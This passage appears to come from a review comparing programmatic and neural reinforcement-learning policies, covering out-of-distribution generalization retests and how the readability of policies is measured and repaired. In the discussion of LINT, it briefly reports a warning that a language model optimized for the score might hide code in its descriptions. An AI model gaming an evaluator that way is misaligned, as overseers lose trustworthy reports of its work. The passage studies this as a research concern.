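The last action can give the network some of the information that a program gets from its position in its loop. On the staircase, the robot has the same perceptions just before and just after it turns right at the top of a step. Its last action was `move` before the turn and `turnRight` after it, so the network can distinguish the two situations. A decision tree with this extra input could climb the stairs too.

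The new network kept a perfect return on 100 by 100 grids in StairClimber, Maze, TopOff and FourCorner. LEAPS had done so only in StairClimber and Maze. A perfect return was impossible in the fifth task, Harvester, because the test ended after 10,000 actions and collecting the large grid's markers takes almost 20,000. There are about 10,000 markers, and the robot needs one action to pick up each marker and another to reach the next cell.

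This network transferred so well partly because it can receive few different inputs. Its perceptions are four yes-or-no facts, which have 16 combinations, and there are five possible last actions, so it has only about 80 possible inputs. Many of these already occur on small grids, and a larger grid mostly repeats them. For a network that receives the whole grid, almost every large grid is new. How far a test is out of distribution therefore depends on what the policy observes.

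Besides changing the inputs, Rajabpour and colleagues trained on every possible placement of the robot and the goal in StairClimber, TopOff and FourCorner, and on five random mazes with the marker in every position. They also searched for good training settings from a list of values that allows 216 combinations. Besides the combination they used, they report four that also transferred perfectly in four tasks. If they tried all 216, only about one in 43 did this well, so someone who trained the same network with ordinary settings might have concluded that it doesn't generalize.

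The comparison with LEAPS is also weak evidence about the best programs a search could find. Hill climbing directly on programs later solved all the small-grid tasks, but Rajabpour and colleagues did not run the programs it found on large grids.

### Parking, where neither kind of policy was reliable

For the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues trained their own policies of both kinds: 30 state machines, using the method of Inala and colleagues, and 15 deep Q-networks, which had done better than two other types of neural policy in preliminary trials. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training. The team then tested each policy from 100 starting positions with gaps in that range and 100 with gaps of 11 to 12 units.

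| Result | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Success rate, test gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all 100 test positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

In the tighter spaces, the success rate fell by 10 percentage points for the state machines and 68 for the networks. But the networks started much higher, and both ended up at almost the same rate. The state machines usually failed in training as well, so their small drop is not much of an achievement.

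The last two rows are more favorable to the programs. The two state machines that mastered the training gaps also mastered the test gaps, while all six networks that mastered training failed at least once in the test. If the kind of policy made no difference and two of these eight policies transferred by chance, both would be state machines only one time in 28. This is a hint, based on only eight policies, that a state machine transfers once it has learned the right routine.

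The retest also helps interpret the perfect score from 2020, because Inala and colleagues reported only the best of five state machines. If one machine in 15 is fully reliable, a group of five will include at least one fully reliable machine about 29 percent of the time. Their published policy may therefore be a good but unusual result of their method.

The networks had a different handicap, because the original task only checked whether a plan was safe and successful. That gives a learning network little guidance, so Rajabpour and colleagues had to design a reward. The car loses points at every step based on its distance from the exit, gets a large bonus for getting out, and gets an equally large penalty for an unsafe move. A different reward might produce better drivers, as it did in TORCS.

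### Designer knowledge in the inputs and the reward

The programs in the earlier comparisons thus used fewer inputs and were often worse at maximizing the training reward, and both differences affected the comparisons along with the form of the policy.

A policy can't come to rely on a coincidence in inputs it doesn't use. The racing programs use only two of the 29 sensors. Suppose one of the other sensors happens to read high before every left turn on the training track. A network may learn to steer left whenever that reading is high, which fails on a track where the coincidence doesn't hold. The parking state machine has the same protection because each of its switching conditions tests a single quantity.

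But someone has to choose the right inputs. In Karel, the designers of the language had already decided that a robot should sense whether the way ahead is clear and whether its cell contains a marker, and the simple network benefited from that decision. Rajabpour and colleagues then added the last action to the inputs because they knew that the robot needed some memory. In racing, the network kept all its sensors, and the designer supplied knowledge through the reward instead. The retests therefore show that networks can benefit from much of the same human knowledge as programs when a designer supplies it through their inputs or reward, which is a narrower conclusion than that networks generalize as well as programs.

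This problem also affects newer comparisons. *EliteTable* (2026), a study of automatic program search, includes documentation of each task in its prompts. For a two-legged walking robot, the prompts explain what every sensor reading means, the order of the motors and how the reward works. A network that starts from random weights and receives only numbers has to discover all of this by trial and error. *EliteTable* therefore describes its experiments as tests of program search with documented task knowledge, not of learning from interaction alone.

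### Finding the policy that generalizes

The 2026 revision, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, replaces the question of whether programs or networks generalize better with two others. The first is expressivity, whether the set of possible policies contains one that generalizes. The second is discoverability, whether the training method can find it. In the three retested tasks, both programs and networks could represent a policy that generalizes. The networks failed in the original experiments because their training did not find one.

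Both conditions are necessary almost by definition, so they don't predict which representation will work on a new task. They are more useful for diagnosing a failure. On a staircase, a decision tree fails on expressivity if its input doesn't include the last action. In TopOff, LEAPS failed on discoverability because Karel can express a loop that works for a row of any length, but the search did not find it.

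Discoverability is difficult because several policies can earn the same training return and only some of them generalize. One Harvester program found by hill climbing contains this loop:

```
WHILE ( leftIsClear ) ( REPEAT 14 ( move ; pickMarker ) ; turnRight )
```

On the 8 by 8 grid, 14 moves always take the robot to the wall, and the extra moves do nothing. The program earned a perfect return there. On a grid 100 cells wide, the robot would stop partway along a row and turn. Replacing `REPEAT 14` with a loop that checks `frontIsClear` would remove the dependence on the row's length, but it would not increase the return on the small grid, so the search gains nothing from the change. The designer could make the general version more likely by changing the language, for instance by leaving out `REPEAT`, or reward it directly by training on grids of several sizes.

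### A maze that calls for a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed a test where programs should have a real advantage. In the ordinary Karel maze, a robot can reach the goal by following the wall on its right, which takes almost no memory. Their sparse maze has corridors two cells wide, so the robot doesn't always have a wall beside it. To find the shortest route, it must remember where it has been. Programs can store this information in a stack or a queue, data structures that neural networks often have trouble learning to imitate.

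To write the programs, they used FunSearch, which evolves code with a language model. After 21 rounds, an open-weight coding model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, had written a Python program that uses breadth-first search:

1. Put the robot's cell in a queue.
2. Take the first cell from the queue. If it is the goal, return the route to it.
3. Otherwise, add its unvisited, open neighbors to the end of the queue and go back to step 2.

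The algorithm visits cells one step away before cells two steps away, so the first route it finds to the goal is one of the shortest. It works in a maze of any size.

| Policy | Return, 20 × 20 maze | Return, 100 × 100 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Python program from FunSearch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, trained for five million steps and still reached the goal in only about one maze in eleven. It had not learned to solve the small maze, so its failure on the large one isn't a failure to transfer.

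The experiment is more a demonstration than a fair comparison. The network's result is averaged over 30 training runs, while the program comes from a single run of FunSearch. The task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal by any route, so the scores don't show whether a policy finds the shortest one. Breadth-first search is also in many textbooks, and a language model can reproduce it without learning anything from the maze.

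A more serious problem is that the winning Python program had information that the robot in the proposed benchmark would lack. The benchmark describes a robot that senses only the cells around it. Using instructions in the prompt, the program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal from the simulator, then plans the whole route before the robot moves. It therefore solved an easier problem than the one that motivated the test. Breadth-first search examines cells in order of distance, and two cells that are next to each other in the queue may be at opposite ends of the maze. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes an agent that can jump between them. A robot with only local senses would have to walk back and forth. A stack-based method such as iterative deepening, which explores a little farther each time and retraces its steps, would suit a real robot better.

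But programs can also work without a ready-made map. In *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve policies through repeated trials, the successful programs for an obstructed maze receive only a view of the 7 by 7 cells in front of the agent. They use the agent's previous actions to work out where it is, combine the views into a map, and plan with breadth-first search among keys, doors and obstacles. This is much closer to the problem Rajabpour and colleagues had in mind. A recurrent network with the same view would be a natural comparison.

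### Newer comparisons with equal observations

Zhang and colleagues, whose coding agent read each environment's source code, removed one of the two differences by giving their programs the same observations during play as the neural networks they were compared with. The programs did better than standard neural methods in 15 of 16 tasks. In a navigation task that requires memory, the programs passed 80 percent success after an average of 1,221 steps of experience, while two kinds of neural policy did not reach that level in ten million steps.

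Although the programs and networks received the same observations during play, the comparison still favored the coding agent, because it could read which inputs matter while a network has to learn this. The main tests also used new random seeds for the same tasks, so they measure performance on familiar problems more than transfer to different ones. The programs' advantage did not extend to fine motor control. Programs the agent wrote for simulated running and hopping robots, using recorded data, scored 59.9 on average, compared with 80.6 for the best neural method.

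In *Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt an artificial-life world from 1992 to compare small neural networks with decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules. They ran 4,000 independent trials, far more than most studies in this field. They measured how long the agents survived, which tests performance rather than transfer. The 2018 comparison used three networks and three programs per track. A number of trials similar to that of the 2026 study, run on unseen tracks or larger grids with the same inputs and reward for both kinds of policy, would do much more to settle whether programs generalize better.

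## Up to 2026: who can read the programs, and how large they grow

Researchers have tested readability much less than generalization. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) observed that papers usually presented a few programs and called them interpretable without evaluating this systematically. They also pointed out that a neural network counts as a program if the language has commands for adding layers and nodes, so writing a policy as a program doesn't make it readable.

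### Running, predicting and repairing a policy

"Readable" can mean that a person can work out the policy's action by hand, predict what it will do without calculating every step, or find and repair a fault. A program can make one of these much easier than another, as the one-line cart-pole program from Hu and colleagues shows. It adds -0.16 to a weighted sum of four readings and pushes the cart left if the total is positive, otherwise right.

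Anyone with a calculator can run this program. If the cart is at rest in the center and the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right without moving, the total is -0.16 - 6.6 × 0.1 = -0.82, so the program pushes right. Predicting its behavior is harder, because the weights alone don't show which variable matters most. The angle has the largest weight, but a cart speed of 1 changes the total by 2.1, about three times as much as the 0.1-radian lean does.

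Repairing the program takes still more knowledge. When the cart is right of center, the program is more likely to push it further right. This push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to follow the pole back toward the center. A person who mistook the sign of the weight on the cart's position for an error and reversed it would probably make the policy worse.

### Running time and size as stand-ins for human effort

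Studies with people are expensive, so in their 2025 comparison of about 40,000 policies, Kohler and colleagues looked for substitutes. They started from Zachary Lipton's concept of simulatability, which can mean how hard it is for a person to compute a single action or to read the entire policy. For example, VIPER's decision tree for playing Pong perfectly has 384 questions. If these questions were evenly arranged, a person would need to answer only nine to find an action, but would have to read all 384 to know the whole policy.

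Kohler and colleagues measured the first version by how long a computer takes to choose an action and the second by the policy's size in bytes. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison written out. Without this step, large and small policies of the same kind received almost the same scores, because software libraries hid the difference.

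Trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by running time, but when it was measured by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and return also depended on the task. It was a small network in a moon-landing game and a tree in Pong.

These measures are easy to run and repeat, and the running times agree with earlier user studies of classifiers, in which people found trees easier than equations. But they measure a computer's effort, which differs from a person's. Replacing `s[2]` with `pole_angle` throughout a program makes it less readable as measured by file size, although most people would find it clearer.

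### Rebuilding a program from a description

Bashir and colleagues used language models as substitute readers. Their score, LINT, works as follows:

1. One copy of GPT-4 receives a program and describes its strategy in ordinary language, without going line by line.
2. A second copy checks the description for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first copy tries again.
3. A third copy receives only the description and the rules of the programming language, and writes a program from them.
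4. The score is how closely the new program's behavior matches the original's. Step 3 runs five times, and the best result counts.

They tested 20 MicroRTS programs from a single run of Local Learner, the method that trains against a selected group of opponents. They then made the programs harder to read by adding lines that do nothing. The table gives the share of game states in which the rebuilt and original programs chose the same actions, and the share of matches in which they had the same result.

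| Program compared with the original | Same actions | Same results |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from a description of the original | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Another of the 20 programs, chosen at random | 0.73 | 0.62 |

With 23 useless lines, the description was no more helpful than picking another program at random. Adding useless lines to ten human-written Java programs also lowered their scores, but more slowly. Their score for matching actions fell from 0.98 to 0.85.

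The score therefore changes with clutter, but the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people can understand the programs that GPT-4 can describe. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have far more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, or too little knowledge of an unusual programming language. They also advise against searching for programs with high scores, since the describing model might then learn to hide the code in its descriptions.

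### What researchers have asked people

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which inputs matter, follow the decisions, trust the policy and correct it. The policies included a set of polynomial equations, a long list of rules, and a short Python program from the team's own method, INTERPRETER. The Python program received the highest ratings.

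The ratings measure participants' impressions rather than how well they understood the policies. No question had a right or wrong answer, and participants were told that they did not need to read the policies carefully. All 19 participants were also specialists.

A better test is to ask people what the policy will do and check their answers. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) designed such a study in *ReShap*. Participants see situations from Atari games and a simple policy, such as a decision tree, that imitates a neural network, and have to work out the next action by hand. In a separate part, participants give trust ratings after watching clips of the simple policy and the network playing, but they can form an opinion from the clips without reading any policy.

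In a study for *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched two agents in a simulated disaster zone, read an explanation of their behavior and chose the next move that the explanation implied. This tests how well people can predict moves from an explanation rather than from the program itself, and a clear explanation can accompany a policy that nobody could read directly.

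### Repairs by three volunteers

The best-known evidence that people can repair these policies comes from the LEAPS study. Trivedi and colleagues asked people who could program but didn't know Karel or the tasks to improve three imperfect programs. Three edits raised the return by an average of 97.1 percent, and five raised it by 125 percent.

Only three people took part. The LEAPS paper doesn't describe how they were recruited, but it thanks three participants by name for offering their time, which suggests an informal group of volunteers. For each task, they edited the middle-ranked program from five LEAPS runs, with 30 minutes per program. They could first change, add or remove up to five statements, then tried again with a limit of three.

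| Task | Original return | Three edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The percentages overstate the improvement. FourCorner's return started so low that three edits tripled it, and that increase dominates the average. Averaging the returns before calculating the percentage increase gives a rise from 0.53 to 0.85 (61 percent) with three edits and to 0.94 (78 percent) with five.

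The original FourCorner program mostly turns on the spot and places a single marker. One participant added a `move` and two loops around the existing commands, which was enough to mark all four corners:

```
REPEAT 4 ( REPEAT 9 ( move ) ; putMarker ; turnRight )
```

This repair shows an understanding of the task, although nine moves are too few to reach the next corner on a larger grid. But participants could see an animation of the robot and the new return whenever they changed the program, so they may have found some improvements by trial and error. They made the three-edit attempts second, when they already knew each program. The study also did not compare them with people who wrote a program from scratch, which might have been just as easy.

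### Editing trees, and editing networks

INTERPRETER's developers repaired its programs themselves. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the manual tells players to rescue divers, but the reward comes from shooting enemies. The neural teacher and the program that imitated it therefore failed to bring collected divers to the surface. The researchers added one rule at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
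```

The share of games in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9 percent correlated. One of the program's six conditions tested `Enemy.y`, the opponent's height, so the program performed worse if the opponent stopped moving after returning the ball. Replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` prevented this without retraining. Both repairs took one line, but the researchers already knew about the faults from earlier work. These examples therefore show that the code is easy to change, not that a newcomer would find the faults.

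Recent work has also weakened the argument that only programs can be repaired. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026), GPT-6 Astra edited a simulated robot's 3.62-billion-parameter neural policy. The robot could turn on a stove, but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". GPT-6 Astra changed 65 rows of the table that converts pieces of words into numbers, moving the numbers for unfamiliar words closer to those for words from the robot's training. The edit repaired 48 failures and introduced four new ones, raising success on 765 reworded instructions from 86.3 to 92.0 percent.

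The method is still much less general than editing a program. In 13 further sessions, most of them on different kinds of fault, GPT-6 Astra rejected its own final edit 12 times, and the one edit it kept brought no significant improvement. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus each tried to repair a different fault in a robot policy. Only one succeeded, raising the number of successful attempts from 11 to 27 out of 64. The word table that GPT-6 Astra edited is also unusual because each row stands for a known piece of text, while most weights in a network have no such label.

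### Why a solver can check a tree that nobody can follow

A solver can check each path of a large tree separately, as in the proofs about VIPER's 769-node Pong tree. A person who spent ten seconds on each of its 385 paths would need more than an hour to read them, and explaining the strategy would also require remembering how the paths fit together. Ringer and Tokic therefore require an interpretable policy to be both explicit in form and compact enough to read and simulate.

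Letting each question combine several inputs can shorten a tree. Such questions are called oblique splits because, on a graph of two inputs, their boundaries can be slanted, while those of ordinary questions are only vertical or horizontal. The cart-pole program combines all four inputs in one condition. INTERPRETER limits each question to comparing a constant with either one input or the difference between two inputs. This still provides the subtraction that VIPER's Pong trees lack.

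INTERPRETER trains each tree on a neural teacher's actions, using DAgger or VIPER, a weighted version of DAgger. After ten rounds it keeps the best tree, converts it to Python and merges branches that lead to the same action. The process usually takes a few minutes.

The number of possible differences grows quickly with the number of inputs. Seaquest's 172 inputs form 14,706 pairs, and the tree-building software ran out of memory on games of this size. INTERPRETER therefore first removes inputs that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down. This leaves 54 inputs in Seaquest, or 1,431 pairs.

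### How INTERPRETER's trees perform

With only 16 nodes, the trees outperformed their teachers on textbook control tasks and in the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the teachers in six of eight Atari games. Trees without oblique splits played far worse than the teachers in Atari, even with many nodes. In Pong, VIPER's weights made no clear difference to how well a tree of a given size played.

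On simulated robots, the trees matched the teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper, which have to keep their balance. They also fell short in Tennis, where the player can be on either side of the net. Two 32-node trees, one for each side, did better than a single 64-node tree. This split was easy to design because a person could see that the game has two situations.

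A program can match its teacher without playing well. The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues printed scored 15.5 out of 21. In the 2025 comparison, no tree or small network reached the score that counted as solving Seaquest, even though some trees had 128 nodes and oblique splits.

Oblique splits can also make each question harder to understand. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences remain easy to read because they represent distances. That is true of `Player.y - Ball.y`, but the Seaquest program also contains this condition:

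```
Shark_0.y - Submarine_1.prev_x > 1.24
```

One program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, which isn't a distance between anything. The difference may separate the training examples well, but a reader can't tell from it why the agent takes the action.

The same problem appears in a farming example, where INTERPRETER imitated an expert's rule for fertilizing maize in a simulator. The rule is to apply 27 units on day 39, 35 on day 45 and 54 on day 80. INTERPRETER's program chose exactly the same actions, but it has five conditions, one of which tests whether nitrogen minus plant biomass is below -930.64. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on sensible inputs, but a reader would learn the rule more easily from a one-sentence description than from the program.

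Bashir and colleagues make a similar point about oblique trees in general, which they say include the programs of NDPS, PROPEL and π-PRL. They expect small trees with few inputs to be readable, but not deep trees with many inputs.

Naming a calculation can also shorten a program, partly by moving some of its complexity into a separate function. In Pong, a condition such as `ball_will_miss` could replace a dozen checks. But someone has to write that function, and a reader has to either trust that it does what its name suggests or read its code as well.

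### From pixels to objects

This move is largest when a policy has to work from images. Neural networks for Atari commonly receive four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A tree could test whether a particular pixel is bright, but this shows only whether something is at that spot. To follow a ball, the tree would need separate branches for the many places the ball could be, and more to distinguish the ball from a paddle.

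Programs usually receive a list of objects with their positions. INTERPRETER gets its list from OCAtari, a tool that reads the positions from the game's memory. This is convenient for research, but a robot with a camera has no such memory to read. Other systems use a neural network to find the objects in the image.

A policy can use only the inputs on its list. If the list for Seaquest omits the oxygen gauge, no program can learn to surface when oxygen runs low. In Ms. Pac-Man, an extractor may treat the maze walls as background, although the player needs them to find a route. Longer lists also cause problems. In the 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues, the number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how quickly a successful policy could compute an action.

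If a neural network supplies the inputs, the system is only partly readable. In Qian and colleagues' method, a network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, which the decision tree uses to choose an action. Unlike `Ball.y`, these numbers have no built-in meaning. A person can check whether the seventh number is above a threshold and follow the tree to an action without knowing what the number represents. Accurate answers in their study would therefore show that people can run the tree by hand, but not that they understand why the agent chooses an action.

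Named objects are better because a person can compare the ball's reported position with the image. But the network that finds the ball is still unreadable. If it mistakes a reflection for the ball, the program will follow the reflection, and inspecting the program won't reveal the error.

### How long does an optimal program need to be?

If the shortest good program for a task is very long, no search method can make it readable without changing the language or accepting a lower return. There is little theory about how long these programs need to be, but Shabadi and colleagues proved an upper limit for one family of gridworlds. Each map is a square divided into polygonal regions that allow movement only in certain directions, and the goal is to reach a target region in as few moves as possible.

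These programs consist of loops. Each loop repeats a set of instructions until the agent reaches a particular edge. Each instruction gives the edge to head for next, with alternatives if the agent can't reach the first choice. In one example, the agent spirals inward through four regions to a fifth. The program describes the four parts of a lap once, and the loop repeats them.

For a map with $n$ regions, the proof allows for at most $n^2$ edges. The program needs a new loop only when the path reaches an edge for the first time, so it has at most $n^2$ loops. Loop number $m$ deals with at most $m$ edges and needs at most 12 instructions for each. The total is therefore at most

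$$\sum_{m=1}^{n^2}12m=6n^2(n^2+1)$$

which grows with the fourth power of the number of regions. For the five regions of the spiral, the limit is 3,900 instructions, although a single loop with four main instructions is enough. The result guarantees that an optimal program need not be longer than the limit, but doesn't show that any map requires a program nearly that long.

The limit doesn't depend on the number of moves, because loops can reuse instructions. But the limit counts each coordinate as one unit, however many digits it has. Shabadi and colleagues' separate limit on storage grows with the length of the path, so a program with few instructions could still contain very long numbers. The proof also assumes a known two-dimensional map where actions have no random effects, which excludes most of the tasks described so far.

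Shabadi and colleagues leave open how much shorter a program could be if it were allowed a few extra moves. The answer could matter a lot for readability, since VIPER's Pong tree was much smaller when it was allowed to score one point less.
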